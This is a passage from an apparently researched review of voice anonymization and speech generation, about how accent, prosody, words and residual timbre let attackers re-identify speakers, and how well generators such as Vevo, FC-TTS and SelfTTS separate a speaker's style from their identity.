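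Seo and colleagues conclude that all five systems have significant weaknesses, but every system except VOXLET had an AUC below 0.6, which is weak evidence of leakage from sex and age. The score also doesn't measure accent leakage here, because all 223 speakers were native speakers of American English. They argue from the high P_assoc values that attackers are unlikely to learn a system's regularities, but their classifiers never trained on anonymized speech. Attackers who did train on it have learned to recognize speakers despite every baseline in the VoicePrivacy challenges.

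### Removing the accent and keeping the voice

If accent gives people away, an anonymizer could change it deliberately. Quamer, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *PHONOS*, describe a live system that turns Indian-accented English into American English with a delay of at most 241 milliseconds. To make training examples, they had a speech generator read each sentence in an American accent, stretched the result to fit the original speaker's timing and gave it the original speaker's voice. A translator network then learned to turn the codes for the Indian pronunciation into codes for the American one. (Vevo, the generator with separate controls for voice and manner, can also convert accents, but not live.)

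An accent classifier labelled 13.5% of the original recordings as native English, against 97% of PHONOS's output. The underlying synthesiser alone, without the translator, raised the share to 57.5%. Listeners heard a smaller change. Their average rating of foreign accent on a nine-point scale fell from 5.0 to 4.1, compared with 3.9 for real American speakers. The test covered only four speakers, and Quamer and colleagues did not run a re-identification attack.

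When PHONOS was set to keep the speaker's own voice, the embedding similarity between its output and the original speaker was 0.86 without the accent translator and 0.72 with it. The drop could mean that PHONOS changed the voice as well as the accent, or that the embedding responds to accent.

Yang and Hansen (2026), in *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech*, tried to separate these explanations. They worked with Qwen3-TTS, a generator that clones a voice from a short recording and normally copies the accent with it. Activation steering changes a model's internal values while it runs, without retraining it. Yang and Hansen had the model clone four speakers with Chinese accents and four American speakers, then averaged the values in one of its layers for each group. The difference between the two averages, v, served as an accent direction. While the model generates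 speech, they replace each set of values a in that layer with

a − αv, rescaled to the original length of a

where α sets the strength. A group of four people shares more than an accent, so they randomly altered the pitch and resonances of the reference recordings to keep those people's voices out of v.

In the larger of two models, steering with α = 1 cut the share of output that a classifier labelled Chinese-accented from 84% to 9% and raised the share labelled American from 1% to 89%. Thirteen listeners rated the voice's similarity in timbre to the original speaker's above 4.1 out of 5, slightly lower than without steering. Doubling α moved the voice much further from the speaker's. On recordings of other Chinese speakers, whose speech the researchers had not used to compute v, only 49% of the output counted as American.

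The similarity between speaker embeddings also fell, from 0.84 to 0.76 with one encoder. Yang and Hansen suspected that part of the drop came from the intended change of accent. In their tests, a simple classifier could identify accent from the embeddings of three common speaker encoders with scores of 29% to 40%, where chance is 14%. To remove the influence of accent, they averaged the embeddings for each of seven accents, found the directions in which the averages differ, and deleted those directions from every embedding before comparing voices.

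In the subspace, the drop in similarity shrank by only about a quarter, so most of it was not due to accent as measured. The effect on yes-or-no decisions was larger. With ordinary embeddings, verification software accepted 84% of the steered recordings as the reference speaker using one encoder and 88% using the other. In the subspace, those figures rose to 99% and 95%. For the smaller model, whose accent changed more completely, the software accepted only 88% with one encoder, even in the subspace.

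These results may somewhat overstate how well the method works. Each accent average came from only four speakers, including those in the steering test, so the deleted directions probably contained other similarities between those voices as well as their accent. After deletion, the accent classifier scored 0%, well below chance, which also suggests that the method overfitted to these speakers.

The experiment still shows that ordinary speaker embeddings measure more than timbre. The "timbral" embedding in the Orange and EURECOM study has the same design as one of Yang and Hansen's encoders, so it may carry some accent too. A developer who uses speaker similarity to check for copied voices would therefore count a changed accent as a partly changed identity, and a stock voice with the grandfather's Glasgow accent might score closer to him than the same voice without it. Deleting the accent directions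 gives a better measure of timbre, but it assumes that accent is not part of identity, and a cousin listening for the grandfather might disagree.

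## Words, long recordings and the speakers who stay identifiable

An anonymizer that replaced someone's timbre, prosody and accent would still pass on their words. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) treats hiding revealing content as a separate problem. But a rule that lets a model copy style without identity also lets it copy vocabulary and turns of phrase, so the rule depends in part on how well words alone identify people.

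### Recognising speakers from transcripts

In *You Are What You Say*, Gaznepoglu, Leschanowsky and colleagues (2025) built an attacker that identifies speakers using only transcripts. They trained BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, to tell apart the 921 audiobook readers whose speech is used to train the standard 2024 attacker. Apart from its input, the model works much like that attacker.

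Its EER was 33.7% for women and 36.3% for men, an average of 35%. Even a perfect voice anonymizer would leave this attacker just as successful, because the words would stay the same. In 2024, B5 had an EER of 34.3% against an attacker with the full audio.

The average hides large differences between readers. Reader 1673 had an EER of 1.6%, and the words that identified this reader included "church", "Vatican" and "heretics". Reader 652, with an EER of 16.8%, had read about meat, salad and casseroles. Another reader had an EER of 50.1%. This reader's passages were partly about the military, but many contained no military words. Gaznepoglu and colleagues had begun to suspect that the text was revealing identity because readers 1673 and 652 stayed below 20% after B3, B4 and B5, which have little in common except that they keep the words.

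Some readers had EERs far above 50%, such as one who reached 73% after B5. These high values raise the average and can hide readers who are badly protected. For example, two readers at 73% and 15% average 44%, which looks close to anonymous. Gaznepoglu and colleagues propose counting anything above 50% as 50%, which would lower that average to 32.5%.

### Why audiobooks exaggerate the problem

A mean EER of 35% from words alone seems to contradict T8-1, which passes on nothing except a transcript and scored 49.5% in 2024. The explanation is probably the attacker. When Franzreb and colleagues got 34.8% for a system of this kind, they used a network twice as wide as the 2024 attacker's. With the 2024 attacker, the EER was 48.2%. The larger network can apparently learn vocabularies that the smaller one misses. (The two tests also divided the recordings differently, which may account for some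 of the gap.)

To find the source of the leak, Franzreb and colleagues then counted how often each of 39 speech sounds occurs in each reader's text. Readers whose texts had unusual sound frequencies were easier to identify, with a correlation of 0.59. The easiest was reader 3570, who read *The Theory of the Leisure Class*, published in 1899. The BERT attacker also identified this reader easily, with an EER of 4.1%.

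LibriSpeech readers usually read different books, so software that recognises the book can usually identify the reader. The words say little about how the readers themselves talk, because other people wrote the books. *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* leaves words out of its analysis for that reason, although they can still identify readers within this dataset.

Franzreb and colleagues repeated the test on EdAcc, a collection of conversations between pairs of people with varied accents. After a system transcribed and re-spoke the conversations, the EER was 45.9%, or 43.3% when the attacker had also trained on part of EdAcc. The words in a single utterance of ordinary talk therefore reveal little about the speaker, and part of what they reveal may be the speaker's accent group. Irish, American and Jamaican speakers were somewhat easier to tell from everyone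 else (about 42%) than from speakers with their own accent (above 47%), which suggests that people with the same accent also share vocabulary.

The books in LibriSpeech lower its EERs, so the benchmark makes anonymizers look worse at hiding a voice than they are. This bias doesn't affect attackers that can't use vocabulary, so it grows as attackers improve. Some of the fall in scores between 2024 and 2026 may come from attackers that are better at recognising books. Schneider and colleagues confirm that the 2026 challenge still computes its EERs on LibriSpeech.

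VoxAnon, the balanced set of celebrity interviews, gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Dufour and colleagues took each person's known and anonymized recordings from different interviews, choosing pairs with as little overlap in content as possible. Against the 2026 type of attacker, the EERs were 28.4% for B3, 19.0% for B4 and 29.4% for B5, compared with 14.2%, 11.1% and 17.1% on the corrected 2026 benchmark. Unprocessed speech scored almost the same in both tests, at 3.6% and 3.4%, but the VoxAnon attacker was trained on different speech, so the books may explain only part of the gap.

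### Phone calls

A phone call contains many utterances in the speaker's own words. In *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio*, Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025) used calls between strangers. They compared pairs of calls by the same person on different topics and by different people on the same topic, so that topic couldn't help the attacker. After a system had transcribed and re-spoken the calls, voice comparison failed. Software that compares people's use of language still linked calls by the same person, and it did better with more utterances.

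As a defence, Aggazzotti and colleagues had a language model rewrite the transcript before the synthesiser read it out. This brought the attack close to chance, especially when the model rewrote many utterances together instead of one at a time. The rewriting also removed much of the speaker's phrasing, and with GPT-5 the average utterance shrank from 9.4 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 5.6. The attacker had no rewritten speech to train on, and they expect that an attacker trained on such speech might do better.

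Researchers disagree about how much of this success comes from personal style. *Authorship Verification of Transcribed German-Language Videos* (2026) notes that in earlier work on the same collection of calls, every method got substantially worse once the topic was controlled. *Author attribution as a privacy adversary*, a master's thesis from Aalto University in Finland, concludes that a speaker's linguistic fingerprint mixes topic and style. In its tests, as few as five transcripts were enough for software to re-identify speakers who were not in its training data, and masking names gave no meaningful protection. In *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution*, Aggazzotti, Wiesner and colleagues (2025) found that attribution works about as well on automatic transcripts as on human ones, possibly because the recogniser's mistakes reflect how a person speaks.

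In *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization*, Garg, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2026) tested words against sound for verifying speakers on calls by 1,753 people, after a live anonymizer had processed both sides of each comparison. The table gives equal error rates (%) for 5, 10 and 15 utterances on each side.

| Attacker | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, one embedding per utterance, then averaged | 43.8 | 40.3 | 37.6 |
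| Words only | 39.6 | 32.5 | 28.2 |
| Sound and words | 37.2 | 28.0 | 22.6 |
| Sound, all utterances pooled into one embedding | 37.1 | 28.5 | 22.8 |
| Sound, pooled, retrained on anonymized speech | 15.1 | 8.8 | 7.0 |

Words identify speakers better than sound does only when the attacker combines the utterances crudely. An attacker who pools the sound of all the utterances before computing an embedding does about as well as one who also uses the words. Retraining on anonymized speech helps the attacker far more than either method, so this system leaks more identity through what remains of the voice and delivery than through the words.

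### How weak matches add up

An idealised calculation shows why moderate protection erodes as recordings accumulate. Suppose an attacker with an EER of 25% has one anonymized utterance and 1,000 candidates. The software reports a match for the true speaker 75% of the time and for anyone else 25% of the time, so a match triples the odds that a candidate is the speaker. The odds rise from 1 to 999 to 3 to 999, a probability of about 0.3%.

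Now suppose the attacker has fourteen utterances from the same person, and that the software's mistakes on them are independent. On average the true speaker matches 10.5 times and fails to match 3.5 times. Each failure divides the odds by three and cancels one match, leaving a net seven matches:

odds = (1/999) × 3⁷ = 2,187/999 ≈ 2.19

probability = 2.19/(1 + 2.19) ≈ 69%

Adding more candidates protects the speaker only a little. Among a million candidates, 26 utterances are enough to raise the probability of the true speaker to about 61%. A higher EER protects the speaker much more. At 40%, each match multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the true speaker's matches outnumber the failures by only one for every five utterances on average. The attacker therefore needs about 95 utterances to reach 69% among 1,000 people.

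Both assumptions can fail. If an anonymizer always makes one woman sound like her neighbour, an attacker with more recordings of her will repeat the same mistake. The attacker must also know that the utterances come from the same speaker, which is clear if they come from a single call or user account, or if the anonymizer uses the same pseudo-speaker for her in every recording.

Measurements also show protection eroding as recordings accumulate. Tomashenko and colleagues found that the EER for B3 fell from 22.9% with one utterance on each side to 2.0% with eight. When the attacker had sixteen known utterances but only one anonymized one, the EER was still 13.1%. Someone who releases one sentence therefore keeps more protection than someone who releases a long call. Those figures come from audiobooks, where the shared text may help the attacker, but in Garg and colleagues' study of calls,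 the retrained attacker's EER also halved when the number of utterances rose from five to fifteen.

### Nearly 5,000 speakers

Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, measured how conversation length affects re-identification for 4,949 people from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteer recordings. They measured risk by linkability, the probability that the true speaker's known recordings resemble the anonymized speech more closely than any other candidate's do. The number of candidates ranged from 21 to 22,024. For each speaker, they made 55 attempts in each of 18 set-ups, which combined two anonymizers (B3 and B5), three retrained attackers and conversations of one, three or five utterances.

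With one utterance, most speakers had a linkability near zero. With five, the attackers linked most speakers correctly in all 55 attempts, including those with 22,024 candidates. Linkability rose much faster than in the idealised calculation, probably because these attackers had several known recordings of each candidate and used the full similarity scores instead of yes-or-no matches.

The speakers at risk changed from one set-up to another. Dufour and colleagues listed the speakers whose scores were in the top quarter for each set-up. Only five people were on all 18 lists, while 4,300 were on at least one. There were 166 people who were always hard to link, and 4,574 who were hard to link at least once. Changing the attacker altered the lists least, but the overlap between two lists of easy-to-link speakers still averaged 0.39, where 1 means identical lists. Changing the anonymizer lowered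 the average to about 0.29, and changing the length had a similar effect.

Some of this turnover follows from the method. When one utterance is too little to link most people, many count as hard to link, and when five utterances link most people, many tie for the highest score. Lists of such different lengths can't overlap much. Still, the result for the anonymizers undermines the idea that certain voices are inherently exposed. Readers 1673 and 652 were exposed under every system in the earlier study, but because of the books they read. A developer therefore can't test one system to find the users whom another would fail to protect.

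### Scores other than the EER

Linkability comes from European data protection law. A 2014 official opinion set three tests for anonymous data: nobody should be able to single out an individual, link records about the same person, or infer further information about them. In *Legally validated evaluation framework for voice anonymization*, Vauquier, Srivastava and colleagues turned the first two tests into measurements, which they say the French data protection authority, CNIL, has validated.

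In their test for singling out, the attacker sets a rule, such as "similarity to this known voice above 0.7", and succeeds if exactly one person in the dataset satisfies it. It doesn't matter whether the rule isolates the right person, since an isolated individual is vulnerable even without a name. A random rule that each of N people satisfies with probability 1/N also succeeds surprisingly often:

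N × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N)^(N−1) ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%

A singling-out score of 40% is therefore close to what guessing would achieve, but a linkability score of 40% among 10,000 people would be a serious privacy failure, because guessing succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts.

Vauquier and colleagues tested B1, the oldest baseline, with an attacker trained on its output. From one utterance, the attacker linked 77% of speakers among 20 candidates and 21% among 10,000, compared with 82% and 35% for unprocessed speech. With longer conversations, linkability reached 96% and singling out reached 99%. At one utterance, 1 − EER (equal error rate) stayed around 80% to 90% whatever the number of candidates. Vauquier and colleagues conclude that the EER isn't sensitive to the true risk.

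That stability is partly a matter of definition, because the EER concerns pairs of recordings, and the chance of an error on one pair doesn't depend on how many other people exist. Plotting 1 − EER also makes an attacker's improvements look small, since halving the EER from 10% to 5% moves the plotted line only from 90% to 95%. Linkability is more useful to someone deciding whether to release data, because it measures the risk in a crowd of a given size. But the framework assumes that the words don't identify anyone, and it leaves out the test for inference because its designers thought an attack based on guessed traits highly unrealistic. The trait-matching attack on 72 celebrities has since made that judgment look doubtful, at least for small groups.

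Similarity rank disclosure, which Bäckström, Vali and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing*, introduced, measures the leak in bits. The attacker ranks N candidates by similarity to a recording and notes the true speaker's position. Over many recordings, this gives the probability p that the true speaker lands at a particular rank, and the disclosure at that rank is

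log₂(p × N)

If the true speaker came first no more often than anyone else, p would be 1/N and the disclosure would be zero. Identifying one person among 40 takes 5.3 bits. Bits from independent features add up, so an attacker's gains from pitch and vocabulary can be summed. Bäckström and colleagues also found that disclosure grows with the length of the test recording, up to a limit that depends on how much known speech the attacker has.

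*Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* applied this to the 2024 systems with 40 speakers and retrained software. T8-5 and T10-2 both have EERs of about 41% in the paper, but at the most revealing rank T8-5 leaks 0.9 bits and T10-2 leaks 4.8, which is nearly enough to identify the speaker. Much of this difference probably comes from T10-2's faulty test data. B3 and B4 give a cleaner comparison. Their worst leaks are almost equal, at about 2.3 bits, but B3's average leak is twice B4's (0.52 bits against 0.26), even though their EERs are close, at 27.3% and 30.3%.

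Šterns, Bäckstrom and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Linkage-Based Adversarial Framework for Voice Privacy Evaluation* that a score on any such measure shows how one defence performed against one attacker on one dataset, so it isn't a fixed property of the anonymizer. They recommend publishing the raw similarity scores, which would let others compute new measures for old systems.

### NIST's identity leakage benchmark

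NIST also ranked candidate speakers when it tested the five live systems whose leakage of sex and age it had scored. *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems* (Seo, Aulov and colleagues, 2025) compared original recordings of 223 American English speakers with anonymized ones. The table shows how often the right speaker ranked first or in the top 50, and the range of EERs across three verification programs and two pseudo-voices.

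| System | First (%) | First 50 (%) | EER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOXLET | 12.3 | 45.1 | 34–37 |
| RASP | 3.0 | 24.9 | 30–42 |
| Baseline | 3.0 | 24.8 | 32–39 |
| SHADOW | 0.9 | 11.4 | 43–46 |
| PHORTRESS | 0.7 | 10.5 | 47–51 |
| Shuffled speaker labels | 0.5 | 21.5 | – |

VOXLET's users ranked in the top fifty 45% of the time, but fifty candidates are almost a quarter of the pool, and shuffled labels also put the right speaker there 21.5% of the time. The first column is stronger evidence because VOXLET's users came first 12.3% of the time, about 26 times as often as with shuffled labels. They also came first four times as often as the baseline's users, although the two systems have similar EERs.

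With PHORTRESS, the best system, an attacker ranks the right speaker first barely more often than chance. With either PHORTRESS or SHADOW, the right speaker is in the top 50 less often than with shuffled labels, perhaps because these systems push a voice away from its original. If so, an attacker who noticed could rule out the closest candidates.

NIST simulated an ignorant attacker, because the verification programs had trained on ordinary speech and compared anonymized recordings with untouched ones. K2 also looked private against such an attacker in 2020, but then lost nearly all its protection. PHORTRESS's result therefore shows only that ready-made software fails against it, and the leaks from VOXLET, RASP and the baseline are probably larger than the table shows.

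*Beyond EER* (2026) extends this kind of comparison to three collections of recordings and more than 3.4 million trials, and adds accent to the traits it tests. No system was best on every measure, so a developer who chooses an anonymizer by one score may pick one that leaks more by another.

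## Speech generators with separate controls for voice and style

Unlike an anonymizer, a speech generator that follows a style-without-identity rule has to say new words in one person's manner and another person's voice. For the story app, a developer would supply the text of the story, a recording of the grandfather to set the manner and a recording of a voice actor to set the timbre. The grandfather's recording also contains his timbre, so the generator needs a way to keep that timbre out of the new speech.

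### How Vevo filters speech

Zhang and colleagues built Vevo, a generator that passes speech through successively narrower bottlenecks. They expected the narrowing to remove timbre first, then style, and finally the words.

The process starts with HuBERT, a speech model trained on recordings without transcripts. HuBERT turns each fiftieth of a second of speech into 1,024 numbers that together encode the words, style and timbre. When Zhang and colleagues generated speech directly from these numbers and tried to give it another person's timbre, the output was closer to the original speaker than to the intended one.

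A quantizer then limits the information passed on by rounding each slice of speech to the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, as B5's bottleneck does. The quantizer is trained to reconstruct HuBERT's numbers from those entries, so a small codebook preserves only the largest differences between slices. A slice can carry at most 12 bits with 4,096 entries, because 2¹² = 4,096, and at most 5 bits with 32 entries.

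The table shows which characteristics carried over into the generated speech when one person supplied the words and style and another supplied the timbre. The similarity scores compare speaker embeddings. For comparison, real speech scored 0.762 against the target speaker and 0.087 against the original speaker.

| Codebook entries | Similarity to original speaker | Similarity to target speaker | Pitch correlation with original | WER (%) |
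|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quantizer | 0.505 | 0.250 | 0.824 | 5.3 |
| 16,384 | 0.306 | 0.398 | 0.826 | 6.8 |
| 4,096 | 0.236 | 0.403 | 0.797 | 6.9 |
| 32 | 0.161 | 0.426 | 0.706 | 9.7 |
| 8 | 0.109 | 0.392 | 0.675 | 21.8 |

Timbre dropped out before pitch. Adding a quantizer with 4,096 entries cut similarity to the original speaker by more than half but barely changed the pitch correlation. Zhang and colleagues therefore use 4,096 entries for "content-style tokens", which should carry words and manner, and 32 entries for "content tokens", which should carry little besides words. They also merge repeated content tokens, which removes most of the speaker's timing because a vowel held for three time slices is then represented the same way as one held for a single slice.

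Vevo then rebuilds speech in two stages. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, turns the content tokens into content-style tokens, copying the style of a recording of someone else. A second network turns those tokens into a detailed representation of the sound, taking the timbre from another recording. It learned by filling in masked stretches of audiobook recordings, using the rest of each recording as a guide. In effect, "timbre" means whatever stays constant in a recording and is missing from the tokens.

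Content-style tokens carry much less information than raw audio, but at up to 600 bits a second they always have room for the 33 bits needed to single out one person among eight billion. Whether they reveal the speaker's identity depends on what the quantizer learned to keep during training. With 4,096 entries in the quantizer, similarity to the original speaker was still nearly three times the figure for real speech.

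Vevo's results also suggest that speaking style contributes to identity. Given accented and emotional recordings, one version of Vevo copied only the target speaker's timbre, and another copied both timbre and style. Listeners rated similarity to the target speaker at 3.46 out of 5 for the first version and 3.70 for the second. The margins of error overlap, but similarity measured by software was also higher for the second version, at 0.517 compared with 0.486. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues accept that habitual speech patterns, as well as timbre, make a speaker recognisable.

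### FC-TTS and SelfTTS

*FC-TTS* builds on FACodec, a program that splits speech into a single timbre embedding for the whole recording and separate streams of tokens for content, prosody and acoustic detail. The words come from text, so the generator needs only the timbre embedding and the prosody tokens. It leaves out the content and acoustic detail tokens because FACodec separates speech imperfectly, and they may still contain some timbre.

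A second bottleneck summarises the prosody tokens in a fixed number of slots, however long the recording is, and rounds each slot to one of a limited set of codes. This discards moment-by-moment detail but keeps broad patterns of rhythm and intonation. FC-TTS then generates a rough version of the speech from the text and the timbre embedding, and refines it using the prosody codes.

During training, timbre and prosody come from the same person, so the model could learn to take timbre from the wrong input. To discourage this, the designers draw the timbre embedding from a different passage of the same long audio file. They also train one extra network to check the output for the requested prosody and another to check it for the requested timbre. Without these checks, the word error rate on audiobook text rose from 1.9% to 5.9%.

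*SelfTTS* (Ueda, Lima and colleagues, 2026) generates emotional speech for speakers who recorded only neutral speech. One encoder produces a speaker embedding and another an emotion embedding, and training pulls together the embeddings of recordings that share a label.

The method uses gradient reversal to keep speaker information out of the emotion embedding. A small network learns to predict the speaker embedding from the emotion embedding. Training adjusts this network to reduce its errors, but the adjustment changes sign when it reaches the emotion encoder, so the encoder learns to reduce the speaker information available to the network. The method applies the same process in the other direction to keep emotion information out of the speaker embedding. On a scale where 0 means no overlap between the two sets of embeddings, the method scored 0.014, compared with 0.315 for a version with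 ordinary classification training and no reversal.

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025) also train *MF-Speech* on emotional speech, with separate streams for content, timbre and emotion. They penalize mutual information, which measures how much one set of tokens reveals about another.

### Why separation needs assumptions

Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that no method can reliably disentangle arbitrary data from unlabelled examples alone, because different sets of underlying factors can produce the same data.

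As a simplified example, suppose that two independent numbers determine every recording, t for timbre and s for style, and that each follows the same bell curve, centred on zero. Now define two others:

a = (t + s)/√2

b = (t − s)/√2

The variables a and b are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Since t = (a + b)/√2 and s = (a − b)/√2, a generator built on a and b can produce exactly the same recordings in the same proportions as one built on t and s. A learner that has only the recordings, however many, therefore cannot tell which pair is the real one. If it learns a and b, a user who turns up a by 1 raises timbre and style by about 0.7 each.

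The theorem concerns arbitrary data with two or more independent factors, and it does not rule out success in practice. According to *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the theorem does not account for structure in real data that may favour the right answer. A method still needs labels, indirect hints or assumptions built into the model and the dataset.

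Vevo's quantizer assumes that timbre is finer detail than style, and style finer than words. FC-TTS inherits the assumptions of FACodec, which other researchers trained with speaker and phoneme labels, and also assumes that timbre stays constant through a long recording. The FC-TTS paper acknowledges that the boundary between timbre and style is unclear, and asks which of the two a husky voice belongs to. SelfTTS assumes that a few emotion labels describe the part of style worth transferring.

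Labels do not always help separate voice from style. Ueda and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which only one speaker is expressive, so every angry recording is hers and the emotion identifies the speaker. Ordinary gradient reversal trains a classifier to predict the speaker from the emotion embedding, and trains the encoder to make the classifier fail. With this dataset, the encoder cannot do that without also discarding information about the anger.

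SelfTTS avoids speaker labels at this step by comparing the two embeddings directly. This may well help keep Ana's timbre out of the emotion embedding, because her neutral recordings show what her voice is like without anger. But it cannot separate her way of being angry from anger in general, because the dataset contains no other angry speaker. If she clips the ends of her sentences when angry, nothing in the data distinguishes that habit from anger itself. Recordings of more angry speakers would fix this. Ueda and colleagues did not test a case this extreme, since their training data included emotional recordings by eight of the ten English speakers.

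The model also re-voices recordings, so that the emotion encoder receives one person's delivery in several different voices. This teaches the encoder to ignore timbre, but the delivery is still that of the person who recorded it. The strongest attack models against anonymizers were trained on similar material and learned to identify people by whatever remains after the voice is changed.

The grandfather is an even harder case than Ana because other people also express anger, whereas his manner of speaking occurs only in his recordings. No label could mark which parts of it are "him" and which are "style". A generator can separate them only by assuming that identity means timbre, and the experiments on pitch, timing and accent contradict that assumption.

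### Speaker information left in speech tokens

Even timbre is difficult to remove completely. In *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for speaker information in the speech signal by swapping parts of it between speakers. They kept either one person's pitch or their spectral envelope, the broad pattern of resonances that the vocal tract produces. As measured by one common verification network, keeping the envelope preserved 79% of the original similarity to the speaker, and keeping the pitch preserved 26%.

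Most of the information that listeners use lies between 1 and 8 kHz. When 45 listeners rated how alike two voices sounded on a five-point scale, pairs of full recordings from the same speaker scored 4.44, and removing everything above 8 kHz left the score at 4.45. With only the sound above 8 kHz, same-speaker pairs scored 1.24, lower than the 2.29 for full recordings of two different speakers, though those clips sounded unnatural, which may have lowered the ratings. Software can still use the high frequencies. In a test with 100 English speakers, a classifier that received only the band from 20 to 24 kHz identified the speaker in 50% of recordings, where guessing would get about 1%. A generator could therefore leave traces that software detects but listeners don't hear.

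Zhou, Wang and colleagues then tested speech tokens, the compressed codes that Vevo and many other generators use. They sorted HuBERT's features into groups and counted how often each group occurred in a recording, ignoring the order. A classifier given only these counts identified the speaker in 38% to 96% of cases, depending on the HuBERT layer and the number of groups. In the ninth layer, accuracy rose from 38% with 50 groups to 89% with 1,000. This supports Vevo's premise that a smaller codebook retains less information about the speaker, though even 50 groups retained a good deal. Accuracy with tokens from EnCodec, an audio compression program, reached 69%.

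Mehta and colleagues found the opposite ranking in a similar test for their voice converter, SemAlignVC. Their classifier reached 96.7% on EnCodec tokens and 71.7% on HuBERT tokens. The two groups used different recordings and classifiers, and the counting method ignores the order of the tokens, so a low score may mean only that the classifier was too simple.

SemAlignVC's own encoder lowered the figure to 2.84% by forcing its output to match a language model's representation of the transcript, which is close to the transcribe-and-re-speak approach. But to keep the expression, SemAlignVC also gives its generator the speaker's pitch and loudness contours, with each recording's average subtracted. The 2.84% does not cover those contours, and a pitch contour was enough to identify many speakers in the probe by Liu, Jiang and colleagues.

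### Can anyone trace the person who supplied the style?

The important test for a rule that allows copying a person's speaking style but not their identity is whether software or listeners can recognise that person in the output. Instead, these papers mostly measure how closely the output matches the target voice.

In one FC-TTS test, actors supplied the prosody and two audiobook readers supplied the timbre. Software scored the output's similarity to the readers. Listeners judged FC-TTS a better match than FACodec for the reader's timbre in 66% of trials and a worse match in 11%. No reported score measures the output's similarity to the actors. In the main test of prosody, the same actor supplied both the timbre and the prosody, so the test could not show whether a separate prosody speaker's identity carried over into the output.

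SelfTTS took each emotion from an average over the training recordings with that label, so no single person supplied the style. In a test on outside recordings, the output scored 0.86 to 0.91 for similarity to the target speakers, and Ueda and colleagues infer from this that voices do not leak. The word error rate in that test was above 100%, so the speech was barely intelligible. Similarity to the target is also a poor guide to leakage, because it does not always rise when similarity to the source speaker falls. In Vevo's table, cutting the codebook from 32 entries to 8 reduced both.

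Yu and colleagues test whether the tokens for one property also carry information about another, a useful check on the model's internal variables. They score the finished speech by its similarity to the recordings that supplied the timbre and the emotion.

Vevo's codebook experiment comes closest, because the original speaker supplied both the words and the style. But Zhang and colleagues report only an average similarity from ordinary verification software, and their later tables, which cover the finished system, omit even that. The anonymizer K2 did well on a comparable test in 2020 even though it gave almost no protection against a better-prepared attacker.

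The papers therefore do not test whether an attacker who had the generator and old recordings of the grandfather could link the new speech to him. They also do not test whether a cousin would recognise him by his pauses and accent, even in the voice actor's timbre.

Research on fraud offers a partial answer to the first question. Criminals can use a voice converter to speak in someone else's voice during a call, and investigators want to identify the real speaker. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expose Your Disguise*, trained a network called TRIDENT to do this, using speech from seven converters and labelling each recording with its original speaker. *Speaker Contrastive Learning for Source Speaker Tracing* (2024) had used the same labelling. One added branch of TRIDENT estimates which converter made the recording. Another extracts the target voice, and training pushes the network's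 main output away from it.

TRIDENT identified the original speaker of converted speech 91% of the time among 40 people who were not in its training data, given three reference recordings of each. An ordinary verification network was right between 2% and 11% of the time, depending on the converter, and guessing would give 2.5%. With 100 candidates and four converters, TRIDENT's accuracy was 82%. Sending the converted speech over a real phone call lowered accuracy from 91% to 79%. Converting speech twice, through two different target voices, lowered it from 95% to 89% on the five converters tested.

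TRIDENT gets most of its accuracy from training on converted speech, as did the strongest attackers on anonymizers. Without the two added branches, the network still averaged about 85%.

The result does not transfer directly to the grandfather's story. In voice conversion, the original speaker supplies the words and the timing of every sound, whereas a style recording supplies only an example to imitate when speaking a new text. Zhang, Liu and colleagues exclude text-to-speech because it leaves no original voice to recover. That is true of a generator that receives only text. Vevo and FC-TTS also receive a recording of the person whose manner they copy, and they pass on some of its content, so they fall somewhere between voice conversion and text-only generation.

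### Voice cloning as a disguise

A generator that can imitate any voice can also replace a user's voice with a different one. Muletta and colleagues did this with the cloning model XTTSv2, which normally receives text and a sample of the voice to clone. They also gave it a tokenized version of the user's recording, to carry over the prosody, and built the substitute voice from ten other people's recordings, choosing those least like the user's.

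The output sometimes slid back into the user's own voice in the middle of a sentence. Muletta and colleagues think the model was drawing on the user's tokens, which means that those tokens cannot be free of identity, as the method assumes. Their remedy was to run the output through the system again, up to four more times, and keep the version with the highest score:

H = 2(1 − WER)(1 − S) / ((1 − WER) + (1 − S))

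S is the similarity between the output and the user's voice. A version with a word error rate (WER) of 10% and a similarity of 0.2 scores 0.85, while a version with no word errors and a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.18.

The EER was 49% on volunteer recordings and 46% on audiobooks. But the same verification model, ECAPA2, helped choose the substitute voices, supplied S in the formula and measured the EER, so the system had been tuned to avoid detection by the model that evaluated it. Muletta and colleagues leave informed attackers to future work, so these figures are little evidence of how the system would perform against the retrained attackers of 2026.

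Cloning models can also change a voice that the user wants to keep. Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Voice “Cloning” is Style Transfer*, recorded 86 non-native English speakers in the United States reading a standard passage. They cloned the voices with one commercial service, ElevenLabs V3, and two open models, Chatterbox and Coqui's XTTS. The 177 native English speakers who rated the recordings, without knowing which were clones, found the clones warmer, more authoritative and more like a customer-service agent, and said they would trust the clones more. The average warmth rating was 2.4 out of 5 for the originals and 2.8 for the clones.

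The clones also sounded much more like native speakers. An accent classifier assigned every XTTS clone to a variety such as American, British or Australian English, whatever the original accent. A longer sample, about 37 seconds, did not prevent the changes in style. A story app that cloned the grandfather could therefore keep his timbre but lose some of his accent, the opposite of what the style-without-identity rule intends.

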